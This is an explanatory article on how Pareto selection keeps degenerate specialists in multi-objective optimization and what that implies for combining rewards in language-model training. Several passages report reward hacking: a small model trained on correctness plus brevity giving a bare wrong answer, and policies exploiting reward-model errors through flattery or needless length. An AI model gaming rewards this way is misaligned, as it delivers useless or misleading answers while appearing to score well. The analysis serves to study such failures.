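# How Pareto selection preserves degenerate specialists, and what that means for combining rewards

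## Objectives, dominance and rewards: the terms needed

Multi-objective optimization is the search for good candidates when several scores count and no single candidate is best on all of them. For example, an engineer may want a bridge to be both cheap and strong, or a developer may want a language model's answers to be correct, clear and short. The field's standard way of comparing candidates is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. It keeps any candidate that beats all others on one score, however badly that candidate does on the rest, a side effect that researchers have studied since at least 2001.

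Suppose a language model writes four replies to one maths question. A grader scores each reply from 0 to 1 on correctness, clarity and brevity, where higher is better.

| Reply | Correctness | Clarity | Brevity | Replies that beat it on every score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, full solution | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | none |
| Q, compact solution | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | none |
| R, bare guess | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | none |
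| S, rambling solution | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | P and Q |

Pareto comparison eliminates the rambling solution S, because P and Q each beat it on every score. It keeps the bare guess R, which is probably wrong and explains almost nothing, because no other reply is as short. Most people with a maths question would still prefer S to R.

Replies like R occur in real training. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes asking Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. After training for correctness alone, the model worked through the problem in 205 tokens (the word-pieces in which language models write) and reached the right answer, 4. Another copy, trained on the sum of a reward for correctness and a reward for staying under 200 tokens, gave the answer 1 in 8 tokens, with no working. Because a sum is not a Pareto comparison, this is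 not an instance of the problem in the table, but the two are related because in both a useless reply gets its credit from one easy score.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

An objective is one of the several scores by which someone judges a candidate. A candidate's score vector lists its scores in a fixed order, so R's is (0.1, 0.3, 1.0). Candidate A dominates candidate B if A is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. With m objectives and scores f₁ to fₘ:

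A dominates B if fᵢ(A) ≥ fᵢ(B) for every i, and fⱼ(A) > fⱼ(B) for at least one j.

Zheng, Deng and Wang (2025), in *Weak Pareto Boundary*, give the same definition with the inequalities reversed because they minimize objectives, as is common in papers on evolutionary optimization. Dominance leaves many pairs unranked. For example, P is more correct than Q but Q is shorter, so neither dominates the other. The same holds for R and S, even though S scores 0.6 higher on correctness.

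A candidate is Pareto-optimal if no feasible candidate (one that the problem allows) dominates it. The score vectors of all Pareto-optimal candidates form the Pareto front.

Weak Pareto optimality is a weaker condition, requiring only that no feasible candidate beats the candidate on every objective at once. Suppose a second bare guess contains a typing error and scores (0.1, 0.2, 1.0). R dominates it, so it is not Pareto-optimal. But it is weakly Pareto-optimal, because the maximum brevity score is 1.0 and so no reply can beat it on all three objectives. A reply can dominate it only by matching its brevity score exactly, which is hard when scores vary continuously.

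A search of a large space does not find the whole front, so a candidate counts as non-dominated if no candidate found so far dominates it. It may lose that status when a better one is found. If a fifth reply scored (0.95, 0.85, 0.75), it would dominate both P and Q, and only R would remain beside it. *Metaheuristic optimization of power and energy systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes the best-known front from the true front, though some points may lie on both. The two fronts can be far apart. In *Failure of Pareto-based MOEAs* (2001), Ikeda, Kita and Kobayashi objected that other designers of multi-objective evolutionary algorithms (MOEAs) had come to treat "hard to dominate" as if it meant "good".

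### One cycle of an evolutionary algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates and improves it over many cycles. Each cycle scores the candidates, selects some to survive and breed, and varies the survivors to make new ones, either by mutation, which changes a candidate slightly at random, or by crossover, which mixes two parents.

Ikeda and colleagues built a deliberately simple version for their experiments. It starts with N random candidates, picks two parents at random and makes one newcomer from them. If the newcomer dominates a member of the population, it replaces that member. If a member dominates the newcomer, the newcomer is discarded. If neither happens but one existing member dominates another, the newcomer replaces the dominated one. If none of the N + 1 candidates dominates any other, the newcomer replaces the most crowded member, the one with the closest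 neighbours. Once a population reaches that state, existing members are removed only for crowding until a newcomer dominates one of them, so an isolated specialist is fairly safe.

Many algorithms also use dominance to decide which candidates breed. Fonseca and Fleming (1995) point out in *An Overview of Evolutionary Algorithms in Multiobjective Optimization* that evolution needs a single number for this, because an individual's reward is its number of offspring. They review a scheme that David Goldberg proposed in 1989, which gives rank 1 to all non-dominated candidates, sets them aside, gives rank 2 to the non-dominated candidates among the rest, and so on. This puts P, Q and R in rank 1 and S in rank 2. Fonseca and Fleming's own scheme counts how many members of the population dominate each candidate, which gives P, Q and R a count of zero and S a count of two. Both schemes therefore rank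 the bare guess equal to the full solution when deciding which candidates breed.

### Training a language model on one number

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has neither a population nor a dominance test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic recipe with three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of responses and use them to fit a second model, the reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response. Finally, they let the language model generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The language model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses.

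The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true quality the designer wants. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy while true quality stagnates or falls. Li and colleagues adopt a formal condition from Skalse and colleagues, under which reward hacking is possible if some policy has a higher average proxy reward than another but a lower average true reward. Otherwise, a rise in the proxy can never come with a fall in true quality.

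Because the proxy is imperfect, developers usually charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y a response that the policy π generates, r the reward and π_ref the starting model. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. A larger β keeps the policy closer to home.

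The exact solution to this problem is to multiply each response's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from this solution. If two responses start out equally likely and one scores 0.5 higher, the optimal policy makes it about 1.6 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 148 times as likely when β is 0.1. This is true whether the extra 0.5 is deserved or a mistake by the reward model. The penalty limits how far such a mistake can move the policy, but does not detect it.

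A widely used method for making the adjustments is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy generates a group of responses, 64 in that paper's own training run. Each response then receives an advantage, which measures how it compares with its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

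Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. The KL penalty is a separate term.

With correctness as the only reward, the four replies have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.31. P gets an advantage of +0.88, Q of +0.56, R of −1.69 and S of +0.24. With brevity as the only reward, the advantages would be −0.73, +0.37, +1.46 and −1.10 in the same order, and R's would be the largest. S gets a positive advantage in the first case even though two members of its group dominate it, because GRPO compares each response with the group's average on one number and does not take dominance into account.

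Lambert explains that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages on prompts where nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail, because the rewards on those prompts hardly vary. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division and uses rᵢ minus the group mean.

### Three kinds of degenerate specialist

A specialist is a candidate that is excellent on one or a few objectives and poor on the others. Some specialists are valuable, but a degenerate specialist is useless as a final result, and it can be useless in three different ways.

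A candidate that survives Pareto selection may be a dominance-resistant solution, which is far from the Pareto front but almost never dominated by anything the search finds. Ikeda and colleagues defined the term and gave an example in which the task is to minimize x², (x − 20)² and y². The best candidates all have y = 0 and x between 0 and 20. The candidate x = 8, y = 40 scores (64, 144, 1600), which is bad because moving y to 0 would reduce the 1600 to 0 without changing the other two scores. But only candidates with x equal to exactly 8, and y closer to zero, dominate it. Any mutation that nudges x improves one of the first two quantities and worsens the other, so the new candidate fails to dominate no matter how much better its y is.

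Zheng and colleagues measure this with the degree of dominance resistance, which is one divided by the probability that a randomly sampled feasible score vector dominates the candidate. If one sample in a million dominates it, the degree is a million. For candidates that are weakly Pareto-optimal but not Pareto-optimal, like the guess with the typing error, the probability is zero under continuous sampling and the degree is infinite.

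Other degenerate specialists are Pareto-optimal but make a trade-off that nobody would accept. Fonseca and Fleming observed that the best possible performance on one objective often brings unacceptably low performance on another, and that what counts as acceptable is subjective and depends on the problem. This kind is therefore harder to rule out than the dominance-resistant kind, which everyone would judge worse than some other candidate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The dilemma between eliminating dominance-resistant solutions and preserving boundary solutions*, stress that candidates at the edge of a front may be exactly right for someone who cares mainly about one objective.

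They also show that an optimal solution can look like a dominance-resistant one. One of their test problems has two quantities to minimize, and its Pareto front is the set of points where the fourth roots of the two quantities add up to 1. The midpoint of this front is (0.0625, 0.0625). The point (0.0001, 0.6561), near one end, is also optimal, but it has the small gain and large loss typical of a dominance-resistant solution. Compared with the midpoint, it is about 0.06 better on the first quantity and about 0.59 worse on the second.

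R could belong to either kind. A bare right answer ("4" in the remainder problem) is as short as a bare wrong one ("1"), and it would dominate R if the model happened to produce it. R is therefore off the front when considered as a single reply. But if the model cannot solve such problems without written working, guessing may be the best it can do at full brevity over many questions, and a policy of guessing is then optimal and absurd. The four score vectors don't show which description fits.

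The last kind owes its high score to an error in the proxy. Hahami and colleagues similarly describe reward hacking as a policy exploiting mistakes in the reward model, and they cite flattery of the user and needless length as known forms. A fifth reply might be a long, muddled derivation of a wrong answer, which the grader misclassifies as a proof and scores (0.95, 0.3, 0.2). No other reply matches it on correctness, so it is non-dominated. If its correctness had been scored 0.1, as it should have been, P would dominate it.

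Dominance-resistant solutions and absurd trade-offs both appear in the scores as a very low number beside a very high one, though telling them apart takes more work. A false score can't be detected this way, because the muddled derivation has the same profile as a genuine specialist in correctness. A reply that also fools the grader on clarity might score (0.95, 0.85, 0.5), which dominates P, so Pareto comparison would remove the honest solution and keep the misgraded one. Li and colleagues therefore measure damage against a true reward that is not available during training, and note that Pareto optimality among the available rewards is not sufficient. Detecting a false score takes evidence from outside the score vector, such as a second grader's score or a person's check of the proof.

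### Several estimates of one quality, or several qualities

Two graders may estimate the same quality or different ones, and the list of rewards can look the same either way. A reward ensemble consists of several reward models that estimate the same quality. Hahami and colleagues treat the members' scores as samples from a probability distribution over one uncertain reward. In their example, eight of ten members give a suspect response a high score and two give it a low one. The response has only one true value for that quality, so at least some of the members are wrong, and their disagreement is a warning that the scores may be unreliable. The warning can fail, because models that share a blind spot will make the same mistake.

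Multi-reward training, by contrast, trains one policy on rewards that measure different qualities. For example, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to call external software tools. One reward checks whether the output has the required format, and another compares the tool calls with the correct ones. A reply can be well formed but wrong, so one reward can be high and the other low without either being in error. Likewise, P's scores of 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for brevity are both accurate.

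In both settings, an aggregation rule converts the list of rewards into the single number used for optimization. Li and colleagues write the rewards as a vector (R₁, …, R_K) and the rule as f, so the policy trains on f(R₁, …, R_K). Liu and colleagues report that when the rewards measure different qualities, the usual choice is to add them up and apply GRPO to the total. The same rule can be applied to an ensemble or to different qualities, but the result means something different in each case. For example, the minimum of ten estimates of correctness is a cautious estimate of correctness, while the minimum of a reply's scores for correctness, clarity and brevity is the score of its weakest quality, which can be very low even when all three scores are accurate.

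## Why Pareto comparison keeps solutions that are good at only one thing

In the comparison of four replies, the bare guess R survived because of a single score, its 1.0 for brevity. Any candidate that scores higher than all the others on some objective survives in the same way. Suppose B is the only candidate with the top score on objective i. To dominate B, another candidate would have to score at least as well as B on every objective, including i, but no other candidate matches B on i.

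The proof doesn't use B's other scores, so R would survive even with a correctness score of zero. The size of B's lead doesn't matter either, so a brevity score of 0.71 would have been enough for R, since the next shortest reply scores 0.7. If a developer adds politeness as a fourth objective and R does badly on it, R still survives because it still has the best brevity score. The new objective may also keep another poor reply. If the rambling solution S is the politest of the four, P and Q no longer dominate it, and Pareto comparison keeps all four. An extra objective can remove a non-dominated candidate only if some rival has exactly the same scores on all the old objectives.

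The proof requires B to be strictly better than every other solution on at least one objective. R's misspelt copy is only as short as R, so the proof doesn't protect it. B is therefore guaranteed to survive only until the search finds something at least as good on B's best objective, which for some specialists takes a very long time.

This safety comes from the dominance test and disappears when the scores are added up. The four replies have totals of 2.1 for P, 2.2 for Q, 1.4 for R and 1.6 for S. GRPO on those totals would give R an advantage of −1.27 and S one of −0.67, so training would push hardest against R, the reply that Pareto comparison keeps. Ordinary RLHF also works on a single number. The results below come from evolutionary search that uses Pareto selection, so they are only a useful comparison for RLHF.

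### How the number of survivors grows with the number of objectives

A candidate can survive without being best at anything. Q comes second on correctness, clarity and brevity, and nothing dominates it. With more objectives this becomes the normal case, as a calculation with random candidates shows. Let n candidates have scores that are independent across m objectives, with no ties, and let E(n, m) be the expected number that are non-dominated. With one objective there is a single winner, so E(n, 1) = 1. For more objectives,

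E(n, m) = E(1, m−1)/1 + E(2, m−1)/2 + … + E(n, m−1)/n.

If we rank the candidates from best to worst on the last objective, only those ranked above the k-th candidate can dominate it. Since they all beat it on that objective, it survives exactly when it is non-dominated among the first k on the other m − 1 objectives. A candidate's rank on the last objective is independent of its other scores, so each of the first k candidates has the same chance of surviving that comparison, E(k, m−1)/k.

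With two objectives the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, the harmonic number. *On expected number of maximal points in polytopes* points out that this is also the expected number of records in a random sequence. Going down the line, a candidate survives if it sets a new record on the other objective. For 100 candidates the recursion gives these values:

| Number of objectives | Expected non-dominated candidates out of 100 |
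|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 43.9 |
| 10 | 93.8 |

With ten objectives, the dominance test eliminates about six random candidates in a hundred. Real objectives are rarely independent, and the test eliminates more candidates when they tend to rise together and fewer when they conflict. But it is familiar from practice that the test eliminates fewer candidates as objectives are added. *Many-Objective Problems Are Not Always Difficult for Pareto Dominance-Based Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ishibuchi, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) reports that the standard explanation for why these algorithms struggle with many objectives is that almost the whole population becomes mutually non-dominated in the first few generations, and selection stops pushing it towards the Pareto front.

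### A failure with only three objectives

The problem can arise with only three objectives, as in an example from Ikeda and colleagues that minimizes x², (x − 20)² and y², with x and y between −50 and 50. Only candidates with x exactly 8 can dominate the candidate x = 8, y = 40. A dominating candidate must do at least as well on x², which requires x between −8 and 8, and on (x − 20)², which requires x between 8 and 32.

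The dominating candidates therefore lie on a line segment, which has no area, so a mutation that shifts x by a random continuous amount almost never lands on it. The point x = 12, y = 6 is much closer to optimal, but it does not dominate because its score of 144 on the first objective is worse than 64.

A point such as x = −3, y = 10 is comparatively easy to remove. Moving x towards zero improves both of the first two objectives, so a whole region of candidates dominates it. Candidates are dominance-resistant only where x lies between 0 and 20, because the two objectives conflict only there. That strip is 20 units wide in a space 100 units wide, so it contains about a fifth of all candidates. The optimal solutions are only those on the strip's centre line.

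Ikeda and colleagues ran their simple Pareto-based algorithm on this problem with a population of 100, random mutations of a fixed typical size and no crossover. The population spread over the entire strip, with y ranging from −50 to 50. For comparison, they also ran the predator-prey model, an earlier method that never tests dominance. Simulated predators roam among the candidates, and each removes the worst candidate within its reach on one particular objective. That population gathered close to the line y = 0, though unevenly and with gaps. A predator assigned to y² can remove the candidate at y = 40 despite its good values of x² and (x − 20)², because the predator compares candidates only on y².

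On another problem, with two objectives, the Pareto-based algorithm did better. It kept a wide front and very few non-optimal candidates, while the predator-prey model either kept many non-optimal candidates or, when its mutations shrank over time, collapsed into a few clusters. So dominance is not a bad way to compare candidates in general.

The failure also depends on how the algorithm makes new candidates. A mutation that changes y and leaves x alone would immediately produce a dominating candidate. According to the paper, an algorithm that stores its variables as strings of bits and flips the bits one at a time can escape the failure this way, but rotating the problem's axes prevents this.

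The example is one of what Ikeda and colleagues call block-separable problems, where one group of variables determines some of the objectives and a second group determines the rest. Suppose a bicycle's frame alone determines its weight and stiffness, and its lamp alone determines brightness and battery life. Take a bicycle with a Pareto-optimal frame and a very poor lamp. A bicycle that dominates it must be at least as light and at least as stiff. Since no frame can improve on either of these without being worse on the other, the new frame must match the old one exactly on both, and any improvement must come from the lamp.

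The paper proves this for any two such groups, and also proves that a solution to the whole problem is optimal exactly when both of its parts are optimal. Since exact matches usually make up a tiny share of the possible frames, almost nothing the search generates will dominate the bicycle, however bad its lamp is.

This argument depends on exact ties being rare, but they are common when a score is a pass-or-fail check, as rewards for correct formatting often are. Any better reply that also passes the check then dominates a well-formatted bad reply.

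### How hard a specialist is to dominate

Zheng and colleagues study what they call the weak Pareto boundary, the set of score vectors that are weakly Pareto-optimal but not Pareto-optimal. They use the degree of dominance resistance, which is one divided by the chance of sampling a vector that dominates a given one. The degree is infinite on this boundary because any dominating vector must tie with the vector it dominates on at least one objective. The vectors that tie form a surface with no volume, so random sampling has zero probability of hitting it.

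Close to the boundary the degree is finite, and it depends on how many of the candidate's objectives can't be improved without making something else worse. The simplest case has three objectives to minimize and one perfect solution at (0, 0, 0). The vectors that dominate (0.01, 1, 1) fill a box with a volume of 0.01, while those that dominate (0.01, 0.01, 1) fill a box with a volume of 0.0001. A candidate that is nearly perfect on two objectives and bad on the third is therefore 100 times harder to dominate than one that is nearly perfect on only one.

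Zheng and colleagues derive the general rule for how resistance grows near a boundary. They sort boundaries by the number of stuck objectives, ν, which runs from 1 to one less than the number of objectives. At a small distance Δ from the boundary, the dominating volume shrinks in proportion to Δ^ν, so the degree of resistance grows as 1/Δ^ν. Halving the distance doubles the resistance when ν is 1 and quadruples it when ν is 2. In their fitted curves for a flat front with three objectives, a candidate at a distance of 0.01 from a boundary with ν = 2 is about 30 times as resistant as one at the same distance from a boundary with ν = 1. At 0.001, it is about 300 times as resistant.

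The ordering is reliable only near the boundary. Farther away, it can reverse if the candidate's bad scores are nearly acceptable. The calculation also assumes that new score vectors are drawn uniformly from the whole feasible region, whereas an evolutionary algorithm mostly produces variants of its current members. The degree is therefore better evidence of a problem's shape than of how many generations a particular algorithm will need.

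The experimental results match the theory, though. The team tested three algorithms, each with some defence against dominance-resistant solutions, and counted the resistant candidates near each category of boundary over all generations of 30 runs. On a problem with five objectives and a flat front, an algorithm that used a relaxed form of dominance had about 435 resistant candidates near boundaries with ν = 1, 21,400 near ν = 2, 391,000 near ν = 3 and 3.9 million near ν = 4. The counts also rose with ν in nearly every other test. The exceptions were two problems with a convex front, on which an algorithm that splits the task into many single-objective problems had more resistant candidates near ν = 1 than near ν = 2.

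Lengthening the boundary, which lets the bad scores get worse, affected the algorithms unequally. When Zheng and colleagues increased the parameter that controls this length by a factor of 10,000, the number of resistant candidates grew from about 238,000 to 371,000 in the relaxed-dominance algorithm, and from about 73,000 to 826,000 in an algorithm that ranks candidates by how much extra volume of score space they dominate. A final comparison of six algorithms on 16 problems had no overall winner, and the most successful algorithm was best on six of the problems.

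### Crowding distance and the reward for being isolated

Once most of the population is non-dominated, the algorithm needs a second rule to choose which solutions to keep. In many algorithms that rule favours diversity, so that the final set covers the whole front. The best-known example is NSGA-II (Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II), which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues introduced in 2000. It fills the next generation with rank 1 first, then rank 2, and so on. When a rank does not fit completely, NSGA-II keeps the members of that rank with the largest crowding distance.

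The algorithm computes this distance by sorting the members of the rank on each objective in turn. For a member with neighbours on both sides, it divides the gap between those neighbours by the full range of the objective, then adds up the results over all objectives. Members at either end of an objective have only one neighbour, and NSGA-II gives them an infinite distance.

Suppose NSGA-II has room for only two of the three non-dominated replies, P, Q and R. P and R are at opposite ends of every objective, so both have an infinite crowding distance. Q is between them on every objective. The gap between its neighbours is the full range, which counts as 1, so its distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. NSGA-II therefore keeps P, the full solution, and R, the bare guess, and discards Q, the compact solution that many people would have chosen. Even without its brevity score, R would have an infinite distance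 as long as it stayed in rank 1, because NSGA-II gives an infinite distance to the worst member on each objective as well as the best.

With more candidates, few have an infinite crowding distance, but isolated ones still have large distances. Ishibuchi and colleagues give an example with three objectives to minimize, where the Pareto front is the set of points whose three non-negative scores add up to 1. The point (0.000001, 0.000001, 100) is terrible, but only a candidate whose first two scores are both at most one millionth can dominate it. It and similar points, such as (0.0000005, 0.000002, 50), do not dominate each other. These points are far apart on the third objective, so crowding distance is likely to rank them above the closely packed solutions near the front.

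The effect can undo progress that the search has already made. In *Enabling Dominance Resistance in Visualisable Distance-Based Many-Objective Problems*, Fieldsend (2016) designed test problems whose candidates are points on a square, so the search is easy to watch. Each objective is the distance to the nearest of several spots marked for it, and smaller is better. Some areas of the square lack spots for one or more objectives, so candidates there do badly on those objectives and well on the rest.

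On two of the five problems, NSGA-II had concentrated its population in the optimal areas after 10,000 evaluations, but after 100,000 the population had moved almost entirely to the resistant areas. Fieldsend hypothesizes that the good solutions were packed closely together and were replaced by more widely spaced bad ones. The algorithm IBEA, which considers how badly a candidate loses on its worst objective, mostly stayed in the optimal areas, though on four of the problems it often lost one of two separate optimal areas.

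Such a reversal is possible because a candidate that lost to a better one can return if the better one has left the population. Li and Yao (2019), in *An empirical investigation of the optimality and monotonicity properties of multiobjective archiving methods*, measured how often this happens. They ran eight algorithms 30 times on each of 37 problems and compared the final populations with all the solutions the algorithms had produced along the way. On average, about 74% of NSGA-II's final population was non-dominated by this standard, and on one problem the figure was 34%. The rest were dominated by solutions that NSGA-II had found and discarded.

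Li and Yao attribute much of the loss to secondary rules that consider density and ignore closeness to the front. Their best evidence is a comparison using SPEA2, another algorithm of the same type. On a problem with five objectives, 16% of its final population passed the test. When the density measure also accounted for closeness to the front, 100% passed. The experiment did not single out dominance-resistant solutions, so these percentages don't estimate how many specialists survive. But they do show that a bounded population can lose the candidates it would need to eliminate a specialist.

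### Selecting on one objective at a time

Specialists were a problem before anyone used dominance for selection. The software library MOEA Framework includes VEGA (Vector Evaluated Genetic Algorithm) and describes it as the earliest multi-objective evolutionary algorithm. David Schaffer proposed it in a 1984 dissertation, according to *A Niched Pareto Genetic Algorithm for Multiobjective Optimization*, and published it the following year. VEGA fills one subgroup of parents for each objective, selecting only on that objective, and then mixes the subgroups for breeding. Schaffer found that the population tended to split into what he called species, each strong on one objective, while candidates that were fairly good on everything died out.

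This can happen with just three candidates and two objectives, where higher scores are better. Two specialists score (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a compromise scores (0.45, 0.45). None of them dominates another. If a candidate's chance of selection for each subgroup is proportional to its score on that subgroup's objective, each specialist takes 69% of the places in one subgroup and none in the other. The compromise takes 31% in each, or 62% of a subgroup in total. The difference is small, but over many generations it eliminates the compromise. Fonseca and Fleming explain in their overview that mixing the subgroups amounts to ranking candidates by a weighted sum of their scores, with weights that depend on the current population. A compromise with a lower weighted sum than the specialists is therefore selected less often.

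Like VEGA, the predator-prey model compares candidates on one objective at a time, but it removes the worst instead of breeding from the best. Among these three candidates, removing the worst on each objective eliminates both specialists and leaves the compromise. That may be part of why the model did well on the problem where the Pareto-based algorithm failed.

Goldberg's ranking by dominance, published four years after VEGA, puts all three candidates in rank 1. The compromise is no longer at a disadvantage, but the specialists still rank as high as it does. Keeping the specialists can help with breeding, as a later section explains.

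### Which algorithms suffer most, and on which problems

The 2020 study by Ishibuchi and colleagues is the most useful check on how general the problem is. It compared NSGA-II with four decomposition algorithms, which split the task into many single-objective problems with different weights. Each algorithm ran 51 times on each of 18 types of test problem, with up to ten objectives. The main measure was hypervolume, the volume of score space that the final solutions dominate, bounded by a fixed reference point.

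On three of the 18 types, NSGA-II's hypervolume was zero with both eight and ten objectives, because it found no solution that dominated the reference point. On one of these types, its final population was an average distance of about 1,007 from the front, measured by the problem's own distance function. The four decomposition algorithms had averages between 0.001 and 3.8. NSGA-III, which sorts candidates by dominance before it uses the weights, had the highest of these. With eight or ten objectives, NSGA-II ended up farther from the front than a random search that examined the same number of candidates.

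All three types contain candidates that are nearly perfect on every objective but one. To test whether these candidates were the cause, Ishibuchi and colleagues added to every objective a small penalty that grows with distance from the front, so that a distant candidate could no longer be nearly perfect on anything. Even a very small penalty greatly improved NSGA-II's convergence. *NSGA-II With Simple Modification Works Well* (Pang, Ishibuchi and Shang, 2020) likewise attributes the algorithm's poor results with many objectives mainly to dominance-resistant solutions, and reports that slightly modifying the objective values inside NSGA-II is enough to fix the problem.

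However, NSGA-II had the best hypervolume of the five algorithms on nine of the other types. Its populations were usually farther from the front than the others', but they covered it more widely. With other measures, or a closer reference point, NSGA-II was best on between five and eight types. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the view that Pareto selection fails whenever there are many objectives.

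Ishibuchi and colleagues go further and call the troublesome property unrealistic, because in practice one can seldom optimize all objectives but one at the same time. If they are right, much of the evidence against NSGA-II comes from a few popular test problems that have this property. But the remaining test problems may be artificial in a way that favors NSGA-II. In them, certain variables improve or worsen all the objectives together, so changing only those variables always produces a candidate that either dominates the original or is dominated by it. With ten independent objectives, a random change would do this only once in 512 times. Ishibuchi and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of these problems helps NSGA-II.

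Their objection also does not apply to the example from Ikeda and colleagues. At x = 8, y = 40, neither x² nor (x − 20)² is near its minimum. The candidate is resistant because those two objectives trade off against each other and y affects neither. Designs made of separate parts, each with its own trade-off, are easier to imagine in practice than one that is nearly perfect on nine objectives out of ten. Still, the 2001 paper ends with the question of whether dominance-resistant solutions occur in real problems and whether they do serious harm there.

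Later work answers only part of that question. Fieldsend states that in many real problems the designs that are best on one criterion are not Pareto-optimal, but does not say how many. Zheng and colleagues list four settings where researchers have observed weak Pareto boundaries: generating game maps, solving the travelling salesman problem with several costs, minimizing distances to several lines, and problems that arise when a person steers the optimization interactively. The third is a test suite, and the travelling salesman problem is a standard benchmark as often as an application.

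The game maps are the closest to an ordinary design task. Togelius, Preuss and Yannakakis (2010), in *Towards multiobjective procedural map generation*, used a multi-objective evolutionary algorithm to design maps for strategy games, scoring them on pairs of partly conflicting objectives that predict how players will experience them. This example shows that such boundaries also occur in problems that weren't built to contain them. It doesn't show how common they are or how much they hinder the people who use these algorithms.

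## Removing degenerate specialists from a population

Ordinary Pareto dominance keeps the bare guess R because no gain in correctness or clarity can make up for a loss of brevity. The remedies either let a large gain on some objectives outweigh a small loss on another, or favour candidates that do reasonably well on everything. They all select from a population, so they apply directly to evolutionary search. They are only a useful comparison for ordinary RLHF, because it trains a single policy.

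### Limiting the trade-offs

The idea predates evolutionary optimization. Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, objected to Pareto-optimal points where a tiny loss on one objective would allow a disproportionately large gain on another. In one example, the objectives to maximize are x² and −x³, with x ≥ 0. The point x = 0 is Pareto-optimal because raising x always lowers the second objective. But raising x to 0.01 gains 0.0001 on the first objective and loses only 0.000001 on the second. The ratio of gain to loss is 100, and it grows without limit as x approaches zero.

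Geoffrion calls a Pareto-optimal candidate properly efficient if a single number M limits all such ratios. Whenever another candidate gains on some objective i, it must lose on some objective j by enough that

(gain on i) / (loss on j) ≤ M.

Geoffrion also proved that a candidate with the highest weighted sum of scores is properly efficient if all the weights are positive. In the proof, M is m − 1 times the largest ratio between two weights, where m is the number of objectives, so M is 2 for an unweighted sum of three scores.

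The definition allows any finite M, however large, so it excludes very little. Among the four replies, R is properly efficient because a finite list of candidates has only finitely many ratios. *Strongly Proper Efficient Solutions* (2016) finds that with three or more objectives, some trade-offs of a properly efficient solution can still be unbounded.

A practical rule has to set the limit on trade-offs in advance. *On cone based decompositions of proper Pareto optimality* (2016) does this with a relation called M-domination. Wu and Yang (2024) argue that solutions with bounded trade-offs are the most interesting to offer a decision-maker.

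A fixed limit on Geoffrion's ratios can still remove the wrong reply. Moving from P to Q gains 0.3 in brevity and loses 0.1 on each of the other two objectives, a ratio of 3. Moving from R to Q gains 0.7 in correctness and loses 0.3 in brevity, a ratio of about 2.3. With the limit M set to 2.5, P fails the test and R passes. The ratio compares one gain with one loss, so it doesn't account for Q also beating R by 0.4 on clarity.

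### Alpha-dominance

Ikeda and colleagues proposed a rule that adds the gains together. The designer sets a number αᵢⱼ for each pair of objectives, meaning that one unit of objective j is worth at least αᵢⱼ units of objective i. With higher scores better, A alpha-dominates B if, for every objective i,

[fᵢ(A) − fᵢ(B)] + Σ αᵢⱼ [fⱼ(A) − fⱼ(B)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all the other objectives j, and the left side is above zero for at least one i. Setting every αᵢⱼ to zero gives ordinary dominance. The paper defends the approach with an analogy to currencies. The exact exchange rate between dollars and euros may be hard to assess, but it is safe to say that a dollar is worth at least 0.1 euro and a euro at least 0.1 dollar.

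With all the rates at 1/3, Q removes R, the bare guess. Q is 0.3 behind R on brevity, but its lead of 1.1 on the other two objectives counts for about 0.37. P, the full solution, survives because Q is 0.1 behind it on correctness, and Q's net lead of 0.2 on the other objectives counts for only 0.07. At 1/9, Q's lead over R counts for just 0.12, which is less than the 0.3 it trails by, so R stays. At 1/2 and above, Q removes P as well. Rates from about 0.27 to just under 0.5 therefore remove the bare guess and keep the full solution.

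Ikeda and colleagues tested the rule on the problem where their Pareto-based algorithm had failed. The problem is to minimize x², (x − 20)² and y², and the optimal candidates lie on the line y = 0 from x = 0 to x = 20.

| Alpha | Part of the front that remains optimal | Share of the front |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | x from 5 to 15 | 50% |
| 1/9 | x from 2 to 18 | 80% |
| 1/100 | x from about 0.2 to 19.8 | 98% |

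The cut-off points follow from the slopes of the objectives. At x = 2, a small step to the right improves (x − 20)² nine times as fast as it worsens x². When alpha is 1/9, the gain and loss cancel out at this point, and any candidate with a smaller x loses to one slightly to its right.

A larger alpha gathered the population closer to the front. With an alpha of 1/9, the point x = 12, y = 6 can remove the resistant candidate x = 8, y = 40. The new point is 80 worse on the first objective, but its gains of 80 and 1,564 on the other two, multiplied by alpha, can offset a loss of about 183. With an alpha of 1/100, the same gains can offset a loss of only about 16, so a point's x value must be closer to 8 to remove the resistant candidate.

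The rule becomes less effective as a candidate gets closer to the front, because there is less left to gain. Against a candidate at x = 8, y = 5, a rival with y = 0 can still win with an x up to about 0.9 higher when alpha is 1/3, but only about 0.016 higher when alpha is 1/100. This fits the paper's plots, where more candidates remained away from the front at the smallest alpha.

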